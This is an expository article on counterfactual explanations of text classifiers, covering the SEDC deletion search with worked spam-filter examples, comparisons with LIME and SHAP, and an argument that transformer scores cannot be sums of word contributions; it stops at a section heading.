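# Counterfactual Explanations of Deep Text Classifiers, Safety Filters and Refusals

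## Classifiers, scores and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated decision by naming a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. If a spam filter blocks an email but would have let it through without the word "winner", then the presence of "winner" is a counterfactual explanation of the block. Researchers have proposed such explanations for credit decisions, medical risk scores and document sorting. Much of their appeal is that people can check them without looking inside the system.

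Text was an early application of counterfactual explanations, but it has since become a difficult one. The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision is easy to find when the classifier adds up a contribution from each word. Deep networks do not work that way, and they now do much of the classifying, including screening prompts and responses for AI chatbots.

### From words to a decision

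A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Most compute a number, called the score, and assign a label if the score reaches a set value, called the threshold.

The classic way to turn a document into something a program can score is the bag of words: count how often each word occurs and ignore the order. As Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, describe it, each document becomes a row of numbers with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. That can mean tens of thousands to millions of entries, nearly all of them zero. Deleting every occurrence of a word from the document sets that word's entry to zero. The simplest classifiers then compute

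$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, $w_j$ is a weight fixed during training and $b$ is a constant. This is an additive score. Each word makes a fixed contribution, so "free" adds the same amount next to "prize" as it does next to "speech".

A transformer, the kind of deep network behind current language models, takes in all the words in a text and their order, and repeatedly updates its representation of each word using the other words. Its output can still be a score compared with a threshold, but the effect of removing one word may depend on which other words are present. Researchers call this dependence an interaction.

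### The definition

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example. A bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have made the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant learns that this change alone would have been enough, but not how the bank's model weighs income against everything else.

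Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \theta(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x \oplus \delta) = y'.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input, $\delta$ a change, $x \oplus \delta$ the input after the change, $y'$ the label wanted instead, and $\theta$ the cost of the change. The operator $\oplus$ means addition for an income and substitution or removal for a word. The constraint expresses validity, which means that the counterfactual must change the classifier's decision. Whoever sets the problem chooses $\theta$, which for text can be the number of words affected.

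Wachter and colleagues used a penalised version, which folds the constraint into the quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

In this version $y'$ is a target score. The squared term grows as the new input's score moves away from the target, and $d$ grows as the new input moves away from the old one. In practice they solved for $x'$, raised $\lambda$ to give the squared term more weight, and solved again until the score was close enough. For a neural network with numerical inputs, this is nearly the same as training, except that the optimiser adjusts the input and leaves the weights fixed. The same optimisers therefore work, but they can stop at a change that is good but not the best. Artelt and colleagues note that existing methods usually find a valid change but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest.

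A lot hangs on $d$. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance the search preferred to move the earlier grades, which run on a much shorter scale than the exam, and one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6. They settled on

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

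where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature $k$ varies in the data. This distance tends to leave most features alone and change only a few.

The same experiment ran into a problem that is much worse for text. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The remedy was to run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keep the closer answer. This works for one yes-or-no feature, but a document with 200 different words has 200 such features, because each word is either kept or deleted, and that makes $2^{200}$ combinations.

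Wachter and colleagues had a motive that was as much legal as technical. Lawyers were arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues, writing before the EU's AI Act of 2024, held that it gave no legally binding right. They also thought that a full account of how a model works would mean little to a lay person and would expose trade secrets. A counterfactual avoids both problems, and they hoped it could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

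They acknowledged that, for image classifiers, finding the smallest change that flips the label is the same calculation as building an adversarial example, an image whose label changes after an alteration that a person can barely see. Such a change is valid and small, but useless as an explanation. The altered input must also be something that could plausibly occur, which the optimisation problem alone does not require.

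Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state validity as an axiom in several strengths. Weak validity requires that putting the new values into the original input changes its label. Strong validity requires that every possible input with those new values gets a different label from the original. They prove that no method can satisfy strong validity while building its explanations only from new values and returning one for every input. A counterfactual is therefore best read as a fact about one case. For example, an income of £45,000 would get this applicant the loan, but someone with the same income and heavier debts might still be refused.

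### Irreducible, smallest and sufficient

For documents, Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them changes the label but removing only some of them does not. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, extend the definition beyond text and call the first condition "causal" and the second "irreducible". Every part of an irreducible explanation is needed, but a different explanation with fewer parts may exist.

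Suppose a spam filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold of 5. In one message, "winner" scores 4, "claim" and "prize" score 2 each, and the other words score 0.

| Words deleted | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | spam |
| claim | 6 | spam |
| prize | 6 | spam |
| winner | 4 | not spam |
| claim, prize | 4 | not spam |
| winner, claim | 2 | not spam |
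| winner, prize | 2 | not spam |
| all three | 0 | not spam |

Deleting "winner" alone flips the decision, so {winner} is the smallest explanation. Deleting "claim" and "prize" together also flips it, but deleting either one alone does not, so {claim, prize} is irreducible without being smallest. Deleting {winner, claim} flips the decision too, but this set is not irreducible because "claim" is unnecessary. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call irreducible explanations subset-minimal and smallest ones cardinally minimal. Every smallest explanation is irreducible, but the table shows that an irreducible explanation need not be smallest. The longer explanation is still useful, because someone who sees only {winner} would not learn that "claim" and "prize" can push the message over the threshold when "winner" is present.

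A sufficient reason is a part of the input that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the input contains. If deletion is the only change allowed, {winner, claim} is a sufficient reason for the spam label, because those two words score 6 between them with or without "prize". {winner, prize} is also sufficient, but {claim, prize} is not, because it scores only 4 once "winner" is deleted. Sufficiency also depends on which changes are allowed. If a sender could replace "prize" with a word that contributes −3, {winner, claim} would no longer be sufficient.

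The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one element with every irreducible counterfactual. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this, and the overview *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) restates it. It holds because the label stays the same only if at least one word remains from every set whose removal would flip it. In the example, the irreducible counterfactuals are {winner} and {claim, prize}. A minimal set that shares a word with both contains "winner" and either "claim" or "prize", and these two sets are the two sufficient reasons.

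*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, but a deletion counterfactual may not exist, because a classifier may keep its label no matter what text is deleted. Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" to mean new values that are enough to change a decision, which is close to the opposite of the sense used here.

### Attribution scores

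The best-known explanations of classifiers are neither of these. They are attribution scores: one number per word, expressing its share in the output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a text with random words missing and runs each one through the classifier. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a method from cooperative game theory. It starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the classifier's output. A word's score is its average effect over all possible orders, which the software can only estimate for long texts.

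Lundberg and Lee show that both methods describe the classifier in the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

with $z'_i$ equal to 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This is an additive score again, now laid over a classifier that may not be additive. SHAP values are guaranteed to add up to the right output for the complete text. They carry no such guarantee for the text with some words missing, and those are the texts a counterfactual is about.

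Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that attribution scores can fail to reveal which words must be removed to change a decision. For example, a message might contain the words A, B and C. One filter blocks any message that contains A or B, and another blocks only messages that contain both. SHAP values computed on the decision are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C under either filter. Under the "or" filter, the writer has to delete both words to get through, so the counterfactual explanation is {A, B}. Under the "and" filter, deleting either word is enough, so there are two counterfactual explanations, {A} and {B}.

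Computing feature importance for the model's prediction instead of its decision can be worse. In another of their examples, the score is $A + B + 10AC + 10BC$ with a threshold of 1, where each letter is 1 if that feature is present and 0 otherwise. SHAP gives C the largest value, 10, and gives A and B 6 each. But C never affects the decision, because it adds nothing unless A or B is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold without C. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a defect of SHAP, which was designed to explain predictions.

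Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". Counterfactuals also depend on that choice, since deleting a word and replacing it are different changes. But once the change is specified, whether the decision flips is a matter of fact.

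### What needs additivity and what does not

It is easy to run together two claims about counterfactual explanations.

The definition of a counterfactual explanation does not require additivity. In Martens and Provost's version, the classifier is a function from documents to labels, and they use a score only when searching for explanations. Anyone with black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, can test a proposed counterfactual with a single run. Checking irreducibility uses the same test but takes more runs, because in general every smaller selection of the words needs its own. A set of three words needs 6 runs, and a set of ten needs 1,022.

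Methods for finding and ranking changes, however, often do assume additivity, openly or not. One shortcut is to delete each word alone, rank the words by how far the score falls, and then remove them in that order. This is sound if the score is additive. But if the "or" filter gives a score of 1 when A or B is present and 0 otherwise, deleting either word alone leaves the score at 1, so the ranking puts both level with the irrelevant C. The counterfactual {A, B} exists and can be verified in one run, but the ranking doesn't help find it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in LIME, which is that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input.

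### Causes, advice and the world

A valid counterfactual identifies a cause in the narrow sense that changing this input, while holding the others fixed, changes the system's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that this is much easier to establish than causation in nature, because an investigator can make the change and observe the result.

A correct counterfactual explanation may not be useful advice. In one example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of heart attack. "The system would not have warned you if you were not male" may be perfectly correct, but it gives him nothing to do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that even a change within someone's power can be poor advice. Their applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The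 nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's balance, so a $10,000 raise is enough to get the loan, rather than the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

It can also err in the other direction. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider an applicant who follows the advice to earn more by changing jobs. The application may fail again because the move resets the length of employment, which the lender also considers. They distinguish explanations meant to justify a decision, which should include the crucial factors against the applicant even if nothing can be done about them, from those meant to guide the applicant, which should concentrate on feasible changes. Text is easier to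 change than an applicant's circumstances in one respect, because a writer can alter one word and leave the rest alone. However, the classifier's behaviour cannot establish whether the writer should alter it.

An explanation can be correct about the model without being correct about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Classifiers learn similar associations from their data. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word has nothing to do with atheism, but the explanation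 was accurate about the classifier and showed its developers what to fix.

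## Finding the words to delete when the score is a sum

Companies that advertise online do not want their ads to appear beside pornography or hate speech, so filters screen web pages before an ad goes up. Martens and Provost set out to explain why such a filter had blocked a particular page. Their definition of an explanation, an irreducible set of words whose deletion changes the label, has three parts when written in symbols. Let $W_D$ be the set of different words in document $D$, let $C$ be the classifier and let $c$ be the label it gives to $D$. A set of words $E$ explains that label if

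$$E \subseteq W_D, \qquad C(D \setminus E) \neq c, \qquad C(D \setminus E') = c \ \text{ for every proper subset } E' \text{ of } E.$$

Here $D \setminus E$ is the document after deleting every occurrence of the words in $E$.

One way to find such a set is to try deleting each word on its own, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. This always finds a smallest explanation if there is one, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) timed this search in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, using a classifier that predicted people's gender from the films they had watched. The problem has the same form as text, with films in place of words. One person had watched 34 films, and the smallest explanation contained six of them. There are about 1.7 million ways to choose six or fewer films out of 34, and the search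 took 117 minutes. For another person, with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after trying the sets of four.

### The SEDC algorithm

Martens and Provost's algorithm is called SEDC, for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It uses the classifier's score to decide which combinations to try:

1. Delete each word on its own and run the classifier on what remains. If the label changes, that word is an explanation. If not, keep the word as a partial set and note the new score.
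2. Take the partial set whose deletion lowered the score the most, and form every set that adds one more word to it.
3. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already found, since it cannot be irreducible.
4. Run the classifier without the words in each remaining set. Record the sets that change the label and keep the others as partial sets.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once there are enough explanations.

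This is a best-first search, and it can return to a smaller set if adding words to the current one turns out badly. The original pseudocode never removes a partial set after expanding it, so the search could in principle pick the same set forever. Ramon and colleagues remove each set after expanding it, and so does the example below.

Suppose a spam filter has a constant of −1.0 and flags any text that scores above 0. The word "free" contributes 1.4, "prize" 1.1, "click" 0.9 and "meeting" −0.6. A message with all four words scores 1.8.

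| Round | Words deleted | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | 0.4 | yes |
| 1 | prize | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 | click | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | meeting | 2.4 | yes |
| 2 | free, prize | −0.7 | no |
| 2 | free, click | −0.5 | no |
| 2 | free, meeting | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | prize, click | −0.2 | no |
| 3 | prize, meeting | 1.3 | yes |

No single deletion flips the decision. Deleting "free" lowers the score the most, so SEDC expands {free} first and finds that deleting either {free, prize} or {free, click} flips the decision. Someone who wanted only one explanation could stop there. If the search continues, SEDC expands {prize} next, skips the pair it has already found, and finds {prize, click}. Further rounds find nothing new. No explanation includes "meeting", because deleting it makes the message look more like spam.

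### Why the first explanation is a smallest one

Martens and Provost prove that if the score is additive, no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds. The argument is short. Write $w_j$ for what word $j$ contributes to this document's score, and put the threshold at 0. Deleting a set $E$ then gives

$$f(D \setminus E) = f(D) - \sum_{j \in E} w_j,$$

so the label changes once the deleted contributions add up to at least $f(D)$. Number the words from the largest contribution to the smallest, and let $k$ be the lowest number for which

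$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k \geq f(D).$$

If there is no such $k$, no deletion can change the label.

No explanation can have fewer than $k$ words. For a given number of deletions, deleting the words with the largest contributions lowers the score the most, and $k$ was chosen so that even this does not lower it enough when fewer than $k$ words are deleted.

SEDC finds a set of size $k$ that changes the label before it finds any longer one. In the first round, deleting word 1 lowers the score the most, so SEDC expands {1}. The best of the resulting pairs is {1, 2}. All of $w_1$ to $w_k$ must be positive, since a word that contributes nothing or less would not help to reach the total. Because $w_2$ is positive, {1, 2} has a lower score than any set tried before, so SEDC expands it next. The search continues in this way straight to {1, …, $k-1$} and tries adding each remaining word. Adding word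 $k$ gives {1, …, $k$}, which changes the label. Another set in the same round may change it too, as {free, click} did above, but that set also has $k$ words. Any set of this size that changes the label is irreducible, because its proper subsets are all too small to change it.

In the example, deleting "free" alone lowers the score by 1.4, which is less than the 1.8 needed. Deleting both "free" and "prize" lowers it by 2.5, so $k$ is 2.

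The search also takes little computation. To find a 15-word explanation in a document with 200 different words, SEDC runs the classifier at most 200 + 199 + … + 186 = 2,895 times, regardless of vocabulary size. Martens and Provost note that 15 runs would be enough for a score known to be additive, because the words could be ranked once and deleted in order. They kept the slower version because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

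The proof also holds when a word can count more than once. Many classifiers use tf-idf values, which multiply the number of times a word occurs in the document by a measure of how rare it is across all documents. A word's contribution is then its weight times its tf-idf value. The proof still holds because this contribution, though it differs between documents, stays the same within one document whatever other words are deleted.

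A logistic output does not change which words SEDC deletes or when it stops, either. Many classifiers turn the sum $s$ into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This function always rises when $s$ rises, so the deletion that leaves the lowest sum also leaves the lowest probability, and a sum of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The changes in probability do not add up as the changes in the sum do. The message above has a spam probability of 0.86. Deleting "free" lowers it by 0.26 and deleting "prize" lowers it by 0.19, but deleting both lowers it by 0.53.

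Text classifiers often divide a document's list of word values by its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) so that long and short documents are comparable. The proof still holds if this happens only once, before the search, because the contributions stay fixed. But it fails if the document is rescaled after every deletion, because removing one word then makes all the others count for more.

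Suppose the four words in the example start with equal values of 1/2. After two deletions, the remaining two have values of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so their contributions grow by a factor of about 1.41. Deleting "prize" and "click" now leaves a score of −1.0 + 1.41 × (1.4 − 0.6) = 0.13, so the filter still flags the message, although the same pair was an explanation when contributions were fixed. The proof fails here because it relies on each deletion subtracting the same $w_j$, whichever other words have been deleted. Someone with only black-box access can easily run into this problem, because the filter processes each shortened text from scratch, including any rescaling.

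### A filter for adult web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages from a firm that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable pages. Half the pages had adult content, and the vocabulary contained 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on 90% of the pages and kept the rest for testing. The linear machine has an additive score. The non-linear one uses a radial basis function (RBF), which scores a page by how close it is to various training pages. Closeness depends on all the words at once, so this score has interactions.

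| | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pages | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Adult-classified pages explained within 30 words | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation found | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average seconds to the first explanation | 3 | 169 |

The difference in time is mostly because the non-linear machine takes much longer to score a page, and SEDC has to score many pages. Martens and Provost found that backtracking in the search was not the cause. The two columns are for explanations of different classifiers, so the difference in length does not mean that SEDC searched better on the non-linear machine.

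If SEDC reaches 30 words without explaining a page for the linear machine, the proof implies that no set of 30 words would have worked. Such pages contain too much evidence to remove with 30 deletions. Some have many words that each count a little, including one page that needed about 40 deletions, and others have many words that each count a lot. With the non-linear machine, the search may have missed a short explanation.

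In Martens and Provost's test of the linear machine, SEDC explained 76.0% of the pages that the filter had rightly flagged, and the explanations averaged 15.3 words. It explained 90.3% of the wrongly flagged pages, with an average of 9.2 words. A likely reason is that wrongly flagged pages tend to be closer to the threshold, so fewer words need to be deleted. This is convenient, because a page's owner is most likely to ask for an explanation when the filter has made a mistake.

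Some of these explanations helped find errors. The filter had flagged one harmless page because of the words "searches" and "airline". It had flagged another because of seven words that included "investments", "index" and "fund". The most similar page in the data shared 44 of that page's 57 words and was also classified as adult, which showed the developers a kind of page they needed to examine more closely. In other cases the error was in the human label. One page labeled clean had a 35-word explanation that included "explicit", "nudity" and "hardcore".

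A list of the classifier's highest-weighted words would not have replaced these explanations. The list would have needed more than 2,000 words to include an explanation for even half of the flagged pages, and "xxx" was not among the top 10,000. The explanations for 100 pages together used 810 different words, some of them Spanish. They also included innocent-looking words such as "welcome" and "enter", which count as evidence because many adult sites open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

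### Explaining a flag and explaining its absence

All of this concerns pages that the filter flagged. Explaining why it did not flag a page is harder, because "not adult" is the default label. The filter assigns that label when it finds too little evidence of adult content, and deleting words cannot add evidence.

The small spam filter gives a message with only the word "click" a score of −0.1 and lets it through, and no deletion will make the filter flag it. A message with "prize" and "meeting" scores −0.5 and also gets through, but this can be explained by a deletion, because removing "meeting" raises the score to 0.1, enough for the filter to flag it. A deletion can explain why a message wasn't flagged only if the words that count against flagging it outweigh the words that count for it.

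Martens and Provost found that this was true of all 46 adult pages that the linear filter had missed. For one of them, deleting "watch" and "bikini" was enough to make the filter flag it, which shows a developer that those words had kept the filter from flagging the page. For a harmless page, the same search is nearly useless. The resulting explanation might be that the page would count as adult if everything except its few suggestive words were deleted. One could instead look for words to add, but countless combinations would work, and most have nothing to do with the page. Martens and Provost leave that problem aside, and Ramon and colleagues likewise explain only positive decisions.

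### Without the guarantee

Martens and Provost say their proof does not cover non-linear classifiers. With these classifiers, SEDC can return a set that contains an unnecessary word, or miss a smaller explanation made up of different words, and they checked for both problems.

They tested the subsets of each explanation for unneeded words and found none. They then looked for smaller explanations by replacing two words in the explanation with one other word from the page, then three words with two, and so on up to five. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation.

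The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the check skipped any swap that required testing more than 5,000 combinations. By the paper's formula, a page with more than 102 different words exceeds that limit even for the simplest swap, and a page with more than 35 exceeds it when three words are replaced. Several of the paper's printed examples have between 100 and 300 different words. So for longer pages the check mostly did not happen, and smaller explanations could have gone unnoticed.

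Martens and Provost ran a second test on about 20,000 newsgroup posts, which they sorted into seven broad topics. With a limit of 10 words, SEDC explained between 89% and 98% of the linear machine's decisions, depending on the topic, and between 82% and 97% of the non-linear machine's. The explanations averaged two or three words for both machines. With a limit of 30 words, SEDC explained all the decisions. So SEDC can find short explanations quickly even when the score is not additive.

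SEDC may not work as well on deep networks that classify text. Both support vector machines use a bag of words, so they ignore word order and grammar. Deleting almost any word also changes the RBF score at least slightly, so SEDC can rank the words in its first round, but a deep classifier's score may hardly change. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that reads "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." Whichever word one deletes, the classifier still labels the sentence positive with a confidence of 1.0, so a search that relies on single deletions cannot tell which word to delete first.

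Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, divided pictures into segments and used SEDC to find which segments to cover up to change a deep network's label. They then checked whether the explanations for 100 pictures of cats were irreducible. Ninety-six were, and two were not. The other two had 16 and 23 segments, which gave too many subsets to check in the 15 seconds allowed. This is decent evidence that SEDC rarely includes unneeded segments, even on a deep network. However, the check looked only at subsets of what SEDC had found, so smaller explanations may have existed elsewhere in the pictures.

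### Starting from attribution scores

If single deletions are a poor guide, the ranking can come from another method. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) used LIME and SHAP for this in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, and called the resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C, where the C stands for "counterfactual".

Both work the same way. LIME or SHAP first runs the classifier on 5,000 copies of the text with various words missing and gives each word an attribution score. The method then deletes the highest-scoring word and checks the label. If the label has not changed, it also deletes the second word, then the third, and so on. It gives up at 30 words, after five minutes, or when only words with negative scores remain. This order would be the best strategy if the attribution scores were contributions to an additive score.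 For other classifiers it is only a rule of thumb, since a high attribution score does not guarantee that a word belongs in a counterfactual explanation. The final set may also contain unnecessary words.

Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 data sets, three of text and ten of behaviour, such as films watched or Facebook pages liked. They trained one linear and one non-linear classifier on each. The non-linear classifier was an RBF support vector machine for text and a neural network for behaviour. They stopped SEDC at its first explanation or after 50 rounds.

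| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained, linear (average) | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Decisions explained, non-linear (average) | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Data sets with the shortest median explanation, linear (ties count) | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Data sets with the shortest median explanation, non-linear (ties count) | 12 | 11 | 10 |

On linear classifiers SEDC did best, as the proof suggests, but the other two were close behind. On non-linear classifiers LIME-C explained the most decisions. SEDC fell behind only on the behavioural data, where the classifier was a neural network. On the Facebook data it explained 70.3% of decisions, against 93.7% for LIME-C. On the three text data sets it explained every decision of the non-linear machine. Ramon and colleagues trace the failures to cases in which removing any single feature left the score unchanged. SEDC then had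 to pick a feature at random, sometimes several times in a row, and ran out of rounds. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because their copies have many features missing at once, so they can detect an effect that appears only when two or more features are removed together.

No method was clearly best at finding short explanations for the non-linear classifiers. SEDC's median explanation was shorter on two data sets and longer on one, the Facebook data, where a few very long explanations also raised its average to 8.3 features, compared with 3.6 for LIME-C. These comparisons cover only decisions that all three methods could explain, so they exclude the cases where SEDC found no explanation. All three methods did far better than random deletion when there were many features to choose from. For the linear classifier on the newsgroup data, the median explanation had two words with each of the three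 methods and 11 with random deletion.

SEDC was the fastest or tied for fastest in 25 of the 26 comparisons, and its median time was under a second on every data set. But its time depends heavily on how many features it has to remove. In Ramon and colleagues' earlier version of the study, SEDC took up to 212 seconds on the hardest cases, while the other two methods never took more than about nine. On a fraud data set where positive cases were extremely rare, SHAP-C explained only 75% of the neural network's decisions because it often gave every feature a score of zero. Raising the number of copies from 5,000 to 7,000 increased this to as much as 100%.

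Repeatedly checking the label is essential to LIME-C and SHAP-C. Vermeire and Martens tested LIME and SHAP without this check on 100 cat pictures. For each picture, they covered as many of each method's top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to change the label. This changed the label in only 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP.

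## Why transformer scores are not sums of word contributions

SEDC is guaranteed to find a smallest explanation only if each word always contributes the same amount to the score. In ordinary language, a word's effect depends on the words around it. For example, "bad" counts against a restaurant, but "not bad" counts in its favour.

### Negation, redundancy and conjunction

Suppose a classifier gets these four reviews right, and a score above 0 means "positive":

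| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The food was good | positive |
| The food was not good | negative |
| The food was bad | negative |
| The food was not bad | positive |

Let $b$ be the score of "The food was", and let $g$, $d$ and $n$ be the contributions of "good", "bad" and "not". The first two rows require $b + g > 0$ and $b + g + n < 0$, so $n$ must be negative. The last two require $b + d < 0$ and $b + d + n > 0$, so $n$ must be positive. Since $n$ can't be both, no sum of word contributions fits all four rows. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because that has the same effect as changing $b$.

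*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sentiment classifier reads "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" turns the score negative. Additive attribution methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, so someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. A method that reports sets of words can avoid this. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) studies one such method, Anchors, which looks for a short list of words that nearly always preserves the label when the method randomly masks the others. For a restaurant review that included "The service is not bad, prices are fine", the list was "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". "Bad" makes sense as part of a reason for a positive label only because "not" is also on the list. With those four words kept, the label stayed positive 97% of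 the time.

Two other patterns are common in filtering. A message may contain two slurs, either of which is enough for a block (redundancy). Or it may contain two words that are harmless separately but alarming together, such as "bleach" and "ammonia" (conjunction). In their purest form, the scores look like this:

| Words present | Redundancy | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 0 |
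| second only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In a sum, adding the second word must raise the score by the same amount whether or not the first is present. Under redundancy, the second word raises the score by 1 if the first is absent and by 0 if the first is present. Under conjunction, it raises the score by 0 if the first is absent and by 1 if the first is present.

An additive score can still produce the right decisions in these two cases. If each word contributes 1, a threshold of 1 works for redundancy and a threshold of 2 works for conjunction. But an additive score cannot reproduce the scores in the table, and for negation it gets even the decisions wrong.

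### Attention takes an average

These examples show that a good classifier should not be additive, but they don't show whether a transformer can be. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that the transformer architecture makes this impossible.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. It then updates the embeddings in layers, using a mechanism called attention. To update token $r$, the model computes a number $u_{rj}$ for every token $j$ in the text, which measures how relevant $j$ is to $r$. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

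$$\alpha_{rj} = \frac{\exp(u_{rj})}{\sum_i \exp(u_{ri})}.$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The model also computes a value vector $v_j$ from each token's embedding, and the output of attention is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{rj} v_j,$$

which is a weighted average of the value vectors. The layer adds this average to token $r$'s own embedding and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the classifier computes its score from the embedding of a single token. In BERT, a widely used model for classification, this is the first token. In GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, it is the last.

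Unlike a sum, an average of equal values does not change when another is added. Mixing two cups of tea at 60 degrees gives tea at 60 degrees, not 120.

### The proof

If a text consists of one token repeated $k$ times, all the copies have the same embedding, so they are equally relevant and softmax gives each a weight of $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, so their weighted average is $k \times \frac{1}{k} \times v = v$, whatever $k$ is. The score otherwise depends only on the embedding of the token that the classifier reads, which doesn't change with $k$ either, so the score is the same for one copy as for a hundred.

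An additive score for the same text is $b + kw$. If "great" contributes 2 and the constant is 0, the two compare as follows:

| Text | Additive score | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 2 |
| great great | 4 | 2 |
| great great great | 6 | 2 |

They can agree on all three texts only if $w$ is 0.

The proof also covers sums in which a word's weight depends on its position. Adding a $j$-th copy of the token changes such a sum by the token's weight at position $j$ but does not change the transformer's score, so every weight after the first position must be 0. A transformer of this kind can therefore compute an additive score only if that score is constant or depends only on the first token.

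Adding layers makes no difference, because if identical tokens enter a layer, identical tokens leave it, and their embeddings do not depend on how many copies there are. The same argument applies to the next layer. It also holds for several attention heads running in parallel, and for models like GPT-2, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. There, the third token averages three identical vectors instead of $k$, which gives the same result.

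### What the proof leaves out

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers add to each token so that the model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". With these embeddings, the second "great" differs from the first, and the model has some information about how many times the word appears.

Leemann and colleagues reply that to compute a sum, the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a network of BERT's size could not memorise them all. This makes their conclusion plausible but does not prove it, because a network that learns a general rule does not have to memorise every case.

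A second omission, at least as important, is that the proof treats the special token BERT places at the start of every text as an ordinary one. If this token differs from the rest, a text of repeated words does not consist of identical tokens. Suppose attention gives every token equal weight. The special token then has a weight of 1/2 in a one-word text and 1/4 in a three-word text, so the length can be inferred from the average. The model could in principle multiply the average by the length to recover the sum, so the theorem does not strictly rule out an additive BERT.

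The theorem is also about exact equality over all texts up to some length, including unlikely texts like "great great great". A transformer that isn't exactly additive on all of these texts could still be close to additive on normal reviews. We need experiments to find out whether it is.

### Transformers trained on additive data

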